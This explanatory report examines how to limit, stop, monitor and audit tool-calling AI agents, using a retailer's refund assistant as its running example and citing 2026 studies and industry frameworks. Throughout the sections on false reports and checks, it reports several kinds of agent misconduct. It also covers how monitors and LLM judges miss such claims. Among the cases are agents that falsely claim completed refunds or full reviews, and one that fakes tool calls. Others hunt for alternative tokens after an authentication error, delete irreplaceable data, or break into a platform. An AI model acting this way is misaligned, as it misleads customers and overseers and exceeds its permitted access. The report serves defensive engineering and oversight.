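Software kits for building agents supply some of these conditions. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_iter` in CrewAI, a recursion limit in LangGraph, and `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which raises an error when the agent exceeds the limit. AutoGen lets developers define termination conditions, including a maximum number of turns. All the numerical settings on this list limit rounds of work rather than money, so the agency has to write the limit on refunds itself.

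A kit's default iteration limit can protect developers who never thought to set one. One project in the study was safe only because a default limit of three iterations applied. But a default limit isn't tailored to any particular task, and developers can switch it off, which LangChain's documentation warns may lead to an infinite loop.

By default, when Claude Code's classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and hands the decision to the user. If there is no user interface, the program ends. Anthropic chose not to end the session at the first block because every false alarm would then end it. The retailer could be stricter, since an assistant with three tools has few legitimate alternatives when the rules forbid a refund.

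### Agents that don't stop, and agents that stop too early

Hou and colleagues examined the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps without an effective limit. Their analysis program reported 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. That is less than 1% of the projects, but the program missed some loops, including seven that the researchers found when they compared it with general-purpose models on a subset. They identified the loops by reading code, so the study doesn't show how often any of them ran out of control.

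In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, whenever the model returned an empty answer, the code added the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and called the model again. Nothing limited the number of attempts, so the loop would have continued for as long as the model returned nothing, and each call would have cost more than the last because the conversation was getting longer.

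All 68 loops lacked an effective limit, even though the kits offer one. Some developers had left it out, but a limit can also be in the wrong place. If the refund assistant is limited to 15 turns per run but another program restarts it whenever it fails, the total number of turns is still unlimited. For 65 of the loops, the likely damage was a large bill and an overloaded model service. If the loop contains a refund tool and the code generates a new idempotency key on each pass, the damage also includes repeated refunds.

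An agent that stops too early causes a different kind of harm, because it tells the customer that her refund is complete when it isn't. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Jason Liu, 2026) tests a rule that an agent can declare a task complete only by submitting a certificate that links each claim in its answer to the record of a tool result. Ordinary code then checks that the result exists, that the call succeeded and that it concerned the right item and period. The code also recalculates any figure derived from the results. If a check fails, the agent has to keep working.

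The experiment used invented tasks such as looking up values, adding them and comparing periods. In 66 runs that began with the work incomplete, an ordinary controller ended 40 without the necessary evidence. With the certificate, none ended that way. Across 132 runs, which included both complete and incomplete starting points, the agent finished 97 tasks properly with the certificate and 92 without it. The extra checking added about a quarter of a US cent and 2.3 seconds to each run.

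A language model that reviewed the full record did less well. It let 18 of the 66 incomplete runs end too early, and it blocked 21 of another 66 from ending when the work was already done. This reviewer is a more useful comparison than the ordinary controller, whose test for completion was very permissive.

Jason Liu designed both the faults and the checks, so the zero doesn't cover faults that nobody anticipated. The certificate also depends on accurate records, so it can't catch a refund that the agency's code wrongly recorded as accepted.

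Both errors appear in MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together. It distinguishes 14 types of failure, including repeated steps and premature termination, and groups them under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used it to classify failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, verification failures remained common in every set-up. Ignoring the advice also became a common failure when the agent did not choose when to consult. Asking for help therefore has limited value unless something checks that the agent uses the answer.

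*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that have different owners and keep their own data. Its taxonomy has no counterpart to MAST's repeated steps, because MAST's version assumes that the agents share one process. Premature termination still occurs when an agent files its result before another agent has answered its request. The retailer's assistant would make this mistake if it closed a complaint before a supplier's agent had confirmed that the pan was faulty.

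A turn limit stops an agent whether or not it is making progress, so a low limit cuts off difficult but legitimate tasks and a high one lets a stuck agent continue for longer. According to *AgentLoop* (2026), agents usually stop at a fixed budget, at a set point in a workflow or when the model judges that it has finished, and none of these reliably separates necessary exploration from repetition. Where the tools can spend money, the possible loss is a better basis for the limit than the number of turns.

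### How much a run can lose

Suppose the agency limits each run to 25 refunds of at most £200. A faulty run can then pay out no more than 25 × £200 = £5,000, which the retailer may consider acceptable. But the assistant handles many conversations at once, and forty runs with the same fault can pay out 40 × £5,000 = £200,000 while each stays within its limit. A shared fault is quite likely, because all forty use the same model, prompt and code. The count also restarts with each new run, so the total keeps growing until somebody notices.

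These are upper bounds. At the retailer's average order value of £60, 1,000 refunds would cost £60,000, which is still twelve times the limit the agency thought it had set.

The retailer therefore needs a second limit, at the payment account, that covers every run. It took 20,000 orders in the past year, or about 55 a day. If one order in twenty leads to a full refund, refunds come to about £165 on an average day. A daily limit of £1,000 would leave room for busy days and reduce the exposure from £200,000 to £1,000 a day. After a product recall, though, customers with genuine claims would have to wait until an employee raised the limit.

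It also matters where the software checks the total. If each run reads the day's total before it sends a refund, forty runs could all read £900 at the same moment. Each would then be allowed to refund another £100, and the total would reach £4,900. The system that makes the payment has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single step. If the payment company can't do this, the agency can send all refunds through one service that holds the credential and tracks the total.

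### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

Suppose an employee notices the surge in refunds. She can end the runs, which stops the model from requesting anything more, or revoke the credential, so that the payment company rejects new requests. If she does only one, either the credential still works or the model keeps running.

If she ends only the runs she can find, the credential stays valid, and another run or a subagent (an agent given part of the work by the first) may still be using it. If she revokes only the credential, the agents keep running and get an error. An agent in Anthropic's internal incident log responded to an authentication error by searching configuration files for other tokens, and the PocketOS agent found its token in a similar way.

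With forty runs paying out money, revoking the credential they share is probably the fastest way to limit the loss, as long as she then ends the runs. This is much easier if the assistant has its own credential, because revoking one it shares with the retailer's checkout also stops customers from buying anything. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority and then verifying that work handed to other services has stopped too.

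Neither operation recalls a request that the payment company has already accepted. A refund waiting in its queue may go through a minute later, and an email that has left the retailer's system will arrive. Some tasks will stop halfway, with the pan marked as returned and the £80 paid but no message sent to the customer. Staff have to compare the agency's list of requested refunds with the payment company's records, then complete or compensate each task. They should leave the unclear cases until the payment company can confirm what happened, because restarting the assistant too soon could repeat the refunds. Stored idempotency keys make a restart safer, provided that the payment company still recognises them.

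### Who may stop what, and how fast

CoSAI holds that every autonomous agent must have a way for people to intervene immediately. The application developer builds this control, and the organisation that uses the agent decides who may intervene and trains them. Otherwise, an employee who notices a problem may not know whether she is allowed to switch the agent off. CoSAI gives an example with five tiers of intervention, whose response times seem to be upper limits.

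| Tier | Intervention | Trigger | Response time | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | No immediate response needed | Automated |
| 2 | Active redirection | Agent approaching a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| 3 | Pause and review | Breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| 4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
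| 5 | Emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Head of information security or another executive |

Assigning authority in advance prevents arguments during an incident, but the response times are hard to meet. Nobody can receive an alert, understand it and halt an agent within ten seconds unless they are already watching. Even a halt within ten seconds might come too late, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine. A run that issued one refund every two seconds would use up its allowance of 25 in 50 seconds, before the minute allowed for a pause and review had passed.

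The upper tiers therefore work only if software acts first and a person decides afterwards whether the agent may resume. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to containment measures the organisation has already approved, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Suspending refunds when the daily total reaches £1,000 is one such measure. It is easy to reverse, and at worst it delays an honest customer's refund.

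A small retailer has no incident commander and may have no AI operations staff. It can still decide who may switch off refunds on a Sunday night, and give that person a way to do it without contacting the agency first.

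## How does anyone find out that a tool call did the wrong thing?

An employee can switch off refunds on a Sunday night only if she knows something is wrong. Some errors stop a call within milliseconds, but the £42 refund that went to a stranger would not alert her. The amount is below every threshold, the payment company reports success, and the assistant tells the customer that her money is on its way. The first sign of trouble will probably be an email from that customer a week later.

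### From obvious errors to hidden ones

| Error | Example | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The refund call has no amount | The agency's code rejects it |
| Valid call that the tool refuses | The refund exceeds the original payment | The payment company returns an error |
| Successful call that was the wrong one | The refund is for order 7741 instead of 7714 | The first customer asks where her money is |
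| Partial success | A request to refund three items pays for two | The customer checks her bank account |
| False report of success | The assistant confirms a refund that doesn't exist | The customer complains, or nobody notices |

Schema checks catch malformed calls, and error codes show when a call was refused. But every program in the chain may signal success even when the result is a wrong order, a partial success or a false report.

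A wrong call can originate outside the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 82 of 335 failures to the software that turned the model's chosen action into a real operation. That software includes an adapter, which translates the model's arguments into the form the tool expects and can change what a valid argument means. If the payment company counts in pence and the agency's adapter doesn't convert pounds to pence, a correct request to refund £42 becomes a refund of 42p. Tools can also return well-formed but wrong data, such as an outdated order, without raising an error. *RITE* (2026) calls this a silent tool error.

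Even a success code can be wrong. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 158 commands that normally ask the user a question before acting. Seven of the eight agent harnesses they examined close a command's input when no terminal is attached, so the command receives no answer and falls back on a default. With the input closed, 18 of 156 commands (11.5%) returned the success code without doing what the agent had requested. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally require, and one of these created a login key with no passphrase.

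The 11.5% applies only to commands that prompt for input, but it shows that the harness can hide a failure even from a model that reads every result carefully. Yang and colleagues built a wrapper that keeps the input open and tells the agent what the command is waiting for. With the wrapper, false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9.

### What stricter schemas improve

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) distinguish two kinds of validity. A call has interface validity if its arguments match the declared fields, types and limits. It has execution validity if the tool can run it, which requires, for example, that any file it names exists. A call can have both and still be useless for the task, which they call semantic misuse.

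Researchers gave one model the same information about its tools as ordinary prose, as a formal schema, and as a schema with detailed error messages. The model had to diagnose software problems from logs and configuration files within 3 to 12 steps.

| Average count | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with invalid arguments | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed to run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
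| Valid calls that didn't help | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema reduced invalid calls, which software could detect, by about a third. Most of that reduction was offset by an increase in errors that software could not detect, so the average total for the three kinds of error was 6.75 with the schema, compared with 6.86 with prose. The detailed messages made no difference to these averages.

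This was a pilot with eight tasks and a very small model of half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Because the model never solved a task, the experiment can't show whether schemas help an agent succeed. A stronger model that gets the format right may well choose the right call too.

Formatting remains a serious problem for small models that run on cheap local hardware. In *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), Shahriar and Mastoi tested five models with fewer than two billion parameters on 100 prompts, each of which named the tool and supplied every argument. The best result was 79% correct calls, even after a program had removed any text surrounding the call. Only five of 1,000 raw replies were valid JSON, the requested data format. Of the 658 failures, 588 occurred because the program couldn't recover a readable call, and only three because a value was wrong.

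These figures cover only small models, and the researchers didn't execute any of the calls. The figures also reveal little about wrong choices, because the prompts left the model almost nothing to choose. For larger models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's strict settings already prevent most formatting errors.

### False reports from stronger models

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents report their own work accurately. The researchers gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, collections of files to review, such as the code of a billing service. The files fitted into each model's context, so every model could have read them all. The researchers then compared the final report with the record of tool calls. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached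 the model.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of these runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention the unopened files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

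The rates don't apply to other work, since Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the record of tool calls contained the evidence in every case, so ordinary code could have detected the unopened files without asking the agent.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false reports in customer service, which is closer to the retailer's case. The study used 9,876 simulated conversations with eight families of models, and a program had compared the final state of each database with the correct one. In one kind of failure, an airline's agent tells the customer it has refunded $686 to her card, but the database contains no refund.

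Such false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks. Because most conversations succeeded, the claims occurred in roughly one in ten conversations across both kinds of task. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model that reasons at length before answering. That model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

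Developers often have another language model read the conversation and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. If staff could review only 10% of conversations, the best judge would catch 13% of the false claims of success, while a simple classifier trained on the wording of known cases would catch 72%. Half of the classifier's alerts would be false alarms, and it did much worse in a domain it hadn't been trained on. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, so current ones may do better.

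The information a judge receives also matters. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents on robot tasks and found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ended with a claim of completion. A fresh judge that received only the last camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had already received the same images, but most had made their claim without looking again.

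A false report can also lead to further actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page although it had not captured the page. The agent then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. Anyone who checked the calendar would have seen what looked like evidence of a booking that nobody had verified.

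### Checks that don't rely on the agent's word

A postcondition is a fact that must be true afterwards if an operation worked. For the cracked kettle, the agency's code could ask the payment company for the refund and test the following:

```
refund.order   == case.order          (7714)
refund.amount  == case.approved_sum   (£42.00)
refund.status  == "paid"
number of refunds for this claim == 1
```

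The values on the right must come from the agency's own record of the case. If the code took the order number from the model's call, it would look for a refund on order 7741, find one and report success. Testing only whether a refund exists would be even weaker, because it would miss a wrong amount or a duplicate.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* distinguishes the response channel, which carries what the tool reports back, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. A postcondition tests the effect directly. It can return "true", "false" or "unknown". The third value is needed because some systems are slow to show a change, so a payment made a second ago may not appear yet.

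In a simulation with frequent faults, agents had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. Agents that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of runs. Agents that used postconditions and idempotency keys did so in 20%, and task success rose from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the researchers wrote the postconditions by hand for just two tasks. Software can't derive postconditions from an API, because someone has to know, for example, what a correct refund is.

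Postconditions also miss damage that nobody thought to test for. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and made room by deleting a large directory, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its test, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

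An agent may also misreport its own calls, and receipts can help catch this. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that executes the tools creates a signed receipt for every call, with the tool's name, the time and fingerprints of the input and output. Other software then compares the agent's claims with the receipts. It can detect when the agent claims five results but the receipt records three, or when the agent mentions a call that has no receipt.

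The signature matters because a plain transcript can be misleading too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. But a receipt proves only what the tool returned, so a genuine one can still record a refund that never arrives.

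Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept lists, as accountants do with a company's books and its bank statement. Every night, the retailer could compare the refunds the agency's code requested with those the payment company made.

| Agency's list | Payment company's list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Order 7790, £80 | Order 7790, £80, twice | A retry created a duplicate |
| Order 7802, £35 | No refund | The request got lost or failed later |
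| No request | Order 7815, £60 | An employee or another program issued it |
| Order 7741, £42 | Order 7741, £42 | The lists agree |

Reconciliation would have revealed the £8,000 of duplicate refunds within a day, but not the refund to the stranger, because both lists contain the same wrong order. The retailer needs a third list, of the claims customers made, to find that refund.

In a dry run, the tool processes the request before the real call, without changing anything, and returns a preview of what would happen. If the preview for order 7741 included the account holder's name, the agency's code could check whether it matched the customer in the conversation. *StateMirror* (2026) does something similar for coding agents that have wrong information about the files they are working on. Before a proposed call runs, it lists what the call assumes, for example that a file exists, and tests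 each assumption against the real workspace. In *ToolGate* (2026), which attaches conditions to each tool, made-up parameters such as non-existent file identifiers accounted for 8.4% of all rejections. A test for existence alone would let the call on order 7741 through, because that order exists.

A dry run is possible only if the tool's owner supports it, and the data may change between the preview and the real call. It is still worth the extra request before sending an email or making a large payment, because a check afterwards comes too late to stop either one.

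### What a check is worth over fifty steps

Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty pan and gives an agent a task that takes 50 tool calls, each of which the agent gets right 99% of the time. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If checks catch 90% of the errors and the agent repairs them, only one call in a thousand leaves an error, and the chance of a correct result rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

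| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance that 50 steps leave no error |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

Catching 90% of errors therefore has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many. Since the agency can't train such a model, it can write postconditions to catch the errors instead.

The calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next, which isn't true of real agents. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Where they had labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong.

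If the 1% is the error rate after a correct step, the 61% still holds, because every step in an error-free run follows a correct one. But repair becomes harder, because an error that goes undetected for ten steps may have caused several others, and somebody has to undo them all. Agents working on their own never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of runs, and they solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Checking right after each consequential call is therefore more useful than checking once at the end.

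The 95% figure also holds only if the agent can repair the errors it catches and the checks fail independently. If three of the 50 calls send emails, catching a mistake after an email is sent doesn't repair it. If a check's code confuses pence with pounds, the check will miss that error every time.

### What a log has to contain

Once somebody has noticed the stranger's £42, the retailer has to find out how it happened. As the PocketOS case showed, asking the model produces a plausible story but not evidence. The log should connect the payment to a person, a task and a permission. OpenAI lists the minimum a company should collect, which for the misdirected refund might look like this:

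| Entry | Misdirected refund |
|---|---|
| Who started the work | The customer who ordered the kettle, logged in to her account |
| Which agent, on which task | Refund assistant, task 5518, about order 7714 |
| Relevant context and policy | The refund rules in force that day |
| Tool action and destination | Refund of £42 on order 7741, sent to the payment company |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Passed by the agency's code; no approval needed below £100 |
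| Result and actual effect | Accepted, reference rf_9032; £42 paid to another customer |

OpenAI also wants companies to be able to link these entries to their other security records. The retailer should add the credential the request used, the versions of the model and prompt, and the idempotency key.

An investigator can trace the reference number on the stranger's payment back to task 5518. That task concerned order 7714, so the model requested the wrong order. The enforcement entry shows that no check compared the order number in the request with the one in the task. The credential was valid for every order the retailer has taken. The agency could add the missing check today and ask the payment company for narrower credentials.

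All of this requires a shared identifier. If the agency's log has the task number but not the payment company's reference, staff have to match entries by time and amount, and two refunds of £42 in the same minute would be hard to tell apart. The agency can also solve this by sending the task number with the refund request, if the payment company stores such notes.

A log should also record the calls that software blocked, because OpenAI wants investigators to be able to tell an unsafe attempt from an effect that occurred. Full conversations may help explain an action, but they contain personal data, so OpenAI recommends storing references and the details of decisions, with as little sensitive content as possible. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, especially if the log may later serve as legal evidence.

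### Finding the step that caused the failure

Reading logs by hand is slow when a run has a hundred steps and several agents. Researchers are therefore trying to automate failure attribution, which means finding the earliest step that caused the failure and the agent that took it.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several recent models to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. On short records, averaging nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, naming the right step in 52% of cases. On long records, averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 39%. Naming the right agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long records. The percentages suggest that the test set had only 28 long records, so small differences between models mean little.

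Specialised methods have not solved the problem. *FALAT* (2026), which follows dependencies between steps, scored 46.0% on automatically generated records and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on longer real runs, and the best found the first mistake in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published figure. Its small classifier, trained to compare the steps of a failed run with each other, found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of cases. But researchers had inserted those errors deliberately. On two collections of natural failures, the same method scored 27.1% and 37.5%. Inserted errors probably leave clearer traces in the text than an agent's own mistakes do. On inserted errors from agent software it hadn't trained on, the method scored 49.0%,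 no better than always choosing the last step.

These tools are more useful for narrowing a search. On the collection where Duan and colleagues' method scored 37.5%, its three highest-ranked steps included the right one in 77.8% of cases. *FALAT* came within five steps of the error in up to 53.4% of the hand-crafted records. Reading three steps instead of thirty saves an engineer time, but a method that is wrong more often than right is not reliable enough to decide who pays for an error.

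Better accuracy wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for the failure either, because these methods can only choose among the steps in the record. Given the PocketOS run, a perfect method would identify the agent's decision to delete the volume. It could not identify the overly powerful token or the missing 48-hour delay, because neither was a step taken by an agent.

### Who can observe what

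The companies involved each hold only part of the evidence.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can't determine from that |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's input and output, and tool execution if it runs the harness | Whether the money arrived, or which order the refund should have been for |
| Agency | The logged-in customer, the order under discussion, the request and the reply | What happens to the payment later |
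| Payment company | The credential, the refund and any later rejection | Why anyone requested the refund |
| Retailer | Its accounts, refunds by staff, complaints | What the model received and produced, unless the agency shares its log |

The model provider's records of the refund on order 7741 contain a well-formed call and a successful result. The payment company's records contain a permitted refund within the original price. Both sets of records would look the same if the refund had been correct. Only the agency's record that the conversation was about order 7714 reveals the error, so the agency's code has to store which order the conversation is about before the model makes its call.

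If the model provider runs the loop and contacts the payment company directly, the agency and the retailer depend on the provider for much of the other evidence. OpenAI advises companies to find out what evidence a provider that operates the controls can supply. Companies should ask before an incident, since the provider may not have kept what they need.

The payment company is the first to learn that a bank has returned a refund after first accepting it. The assistant will keep telling the customer that her money has arrived unless the company notifies the agency and the agency's code acts on the notice.

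The customer can check her own bank account, and some evidence suggests that such checks matter. In Advani's telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and change the system, false claims of success made up only 3% of failures, compared with almost half in the airline and retail tasks. Telecoms was the only domain where the customer could do this, so something else about the tasks may explain the gap. But the retailer could add a check with little effort by having the payment company, rather than the assistant, send the customer confirmation of her refund.

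## How do published frameworks divide responsibility between application and platform?

Each company behind the refund assistant controls only part of the software and holds only part of the evidence, so none of them can make it safe alone. In 2026, industry bodies, governments and a model developer published frameworks for dividing this work. Many of their ideas come from the way cloud computing companies have divided responsibility with their customers for years.

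### The cloud model and why agents strain it

Under the shared responsibility model, a cloud provider secures the service it sells, and the customer secures its own use of that service. If the retailer keeps its order database with a cloud provider, the provider is responsible for keeping intruders out of its buildings and machines. The retailer is responsible for deciding who gets an account, what each account can do and how to protect the passwords.

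The division of responsibility depends on the product. A customer that rents bare servers manages nearly all the software on them, while one that subscribes to a finished application manages little more than its accounts, settings and data. Some duties always stay with the customer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2025) tells executives "You can't outsource risk", because the customer carries the risk of its data being compromised.

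SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a commentary by technology analysts, says early customers often mistakenly thought Amazon or their software vendor was responsible for protecting whatever they put in the cloud.

Dividing responsibility by layer works well for failures that belong to one layer with one owner. The provider is responsible for a break-in at a data centre, and the customer for a password on a public web page. When the assistant refunded order 7741 instead of 7714, no layer failed in that sense. The model service was running, the credential was valid, and the payment company's system carried out the request. Analysts at SiliconANGLE argue that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. In their example, an agent with a valid identity, approved access to customer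 records and permission to use email sends the records to the wrong person.

A rented model also differs from a rented server in that it selects the next action, while a server runs whatever program the customer installs. The agency writes the refund assistant's instructions, but the provider's training affects how the model follows them, so the provider's product affects decisions that the cloud framework leaves to the customer.

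The cloud model has only two parties, but the refund assistant has at least four. Even between two parties, the division of responsibility can be unclear. Customers are supposed to decide what each account may do, but PocketOS could choose only among the kinds of token that Railway offered.

### CoSAI's layers, roles and hosting models

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) adapts the shared responsibility model from cloud computing to AI. Earlier AI versions of that model had three layers, while CoSAI's has five and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component within them. In responsibility tables, the accountable party answers for the outcome and the responsible party does the work.

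| Layer | What it covers | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Governance, regulation and the decision to use AI | The retailer's refund policy and its choice to automate refunds |
| AI Information | Data, and which of it an agent may access | The customer records the assistant may look up |
| AI Application | The product built on the model | The agency's tools, permissions and refund checks |
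| AI Platform | The services that host and run models | The model provider's servers and any sandbox it operates |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documentation of the model | The model provider's training and its published account of weaknesses |

CoSAI also defines eight roles: model provider, model serving, platform provider, agentic platform and framework provider, application developer, data provider, user, and governance. The model provider in the refund example fills three of them. If it also runs the agent, it fills a fourth, agentic platform and framework provider.

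The payment company fills none of CoSAI's eight roles, because none covers the owner of a tool. This is a serious gap for tool calls, since only the payment company can recognise a repeated refund or offer a credential limited to one order. Railway would have no clear role either, although its API deleted PocketOS's data.

CoSAI illustrates the layers with the example of an attacker who gets past a customer service chatbot's guardrails and extracts personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to planted instructions and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from each other. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data,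 deciding what the chatbot could access and preparing for incidents.

This is more useful than looking for one party to blame, because each party learns which control it has to repair. By the same method, one main failure in the refund on order 7741 was that the agency did not compare order numbers. Another was the retailer's, if it never told the agency that refunds may go only to the person who asked.

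How much each side has to do depends on how the customer obtains the AI. CoSAI distinguishes four hosting models.

| Hosting model | Example | Customer's part | Provider's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented infrastructure | An open model on rented servers | Everything above the machines, including guardrails and monitoring | Machines, storage and network |
| AI platform | AWS Bedrock | The application and its safety systems | A choice of models, computing power and basic guardrails |
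| Agentic platform | CrewAI Enterprise | Workflows, boundaries, choice and configuration of tools, escalation rules | The engine that runs the agents, a tool catalogue, connectors and override mechanisms |
| Finished application | Microsoft Copilot | Settings, business rules and usage policies | The application, its plugins and its safety systems |

On an agentic platform, the customer thus decides when a person must step in, and the provider supplies the mechanism that makes this possible.

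### Accountability that rises with autonomy

CoSAI also shifts accountability as an agent becomes more independent. At levels 0 and 1 of its autonomy scale, a person starts or approves every operation, and the organisation using the agent is accountable for what it does. At levels 2 and 3, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, the agentic platform provider shares it with the developer. Throughout these upper levels, the deploying organisation stays accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and being able to intervene. At level 5, CoSAI advises the deploying organisation to write the provider's accountability into the contract.

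This shift makes sense because a person who starts every action controls the agent directly, but once the agent acts alone, its behaviour depends much more on the people who built its limits and the software that enforces them.

But the rule can also reward developers for adding approval prompts that do little for safety. The refund assistant asks an employee only about refunds above £100, which puts it at about level 4. If the agency changes one setting to require an employee's approval for every refund, the assistant fits CoSAI's description of the lowest levels, and accountability for its actions moves from the agency to the retailer. The refunds may be hardly any safer, since reviewers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through.

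CoSAI partly prevents this by making the developer responsible, at these levels, for an interface that supports informed decisions. An agency that shows the employee only an order number and an amount has not met that duty, so the retailer should judge an approval step by the information it shows the employee.

If the retailer raises its approval threshold from £100 to £500, the assistant becomes more independent, and the platform provider's share of the accountability may grow even though the provider changed nothing and may not know about the new threshold. A provider is unlikely to accept this unless the contract limits what customers may automate.

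### Duties that two parties both hold

CoSAI's assignments conflict over who is primarily responsible for securing tool calls. Its role descriptions give the agentic platform provider primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, with the application developer in a supporting role. But its table for the application layer makes the developer accountable for plugins, data connections and the security of integrations, and the agentic provider only gives support.

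These assignments don't fit together, because the table lists the organisation using the agent as the party that does the work. For the refund assistant, that would make the retailer responsible for designing and implementing the application, which is the work it hired the agency to do. The assignments would fit together if the platform provider did the work and the developer were accountable for it.

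Another table in the CoSAI framework assigns accountability for each kind of prompt. On a platform, the customer is accountable for the system prompt, and the agentic provider is accountable for "tool-calling prompts", a term the table doesn't define. If the term covers tool descriptions, the provider would be accountable for the description of `issue_refund` that the agency wrote.

CoSAI's notes on tool access offer a more workable division, in which the organisation defines the business rules, the developer sets the access boundaries, and the agentic provider supplies a permissions framework. In the refund example, the retailer would decide that customers can get refunds only on their own orders. The agency would write the code to check this, and the platform would ensure that no refund request could bypass the check.

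CoSAI's evidence requirements also seem to conflict with the demand for one accountable party, because they list two for three of the five layers. The two may not contradict each other, since a layer has many components and each could have its own owner. The shared accountability at levels 4 and 5 is harder to defend because it covers the agent's behaviour, which the parties will argue about after a wrong refund. They could avoid that argument by making the platform provider accountable for a call that bypassed a check, and the agency accountable for a check that was missing or wrong.

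CoSAI's summary table of hosting models contains a more obvious mistake. It marks the provider's side as "provider-managed" for every layer in every hosting model, but in many of the same places it marks the customer's side as "customer-owned". These labels contradict each other, because CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider. The lists in the appendix, which the hosting table above is based on, are a better guide.

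The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) announced that its framework assigns "exactly one responsible party" to each component, but the framework itself requires one accountable party. A company that copies CoSAI's tables into a contract should first define "responsible" and "accountable" and remove the overlaps. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to contracts and the law.

### One owner for everything the agent does

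The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides its existing catalogue of 247 control objectives for AI among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) maps these assignments onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and identifies where agents leave gaps.

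It also adds an Agent Owner, who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The owner can have others do the work but still answers for the result. In the refund example, the natural owner is the retailer, since the assistant serves its purposes and pays out its money.

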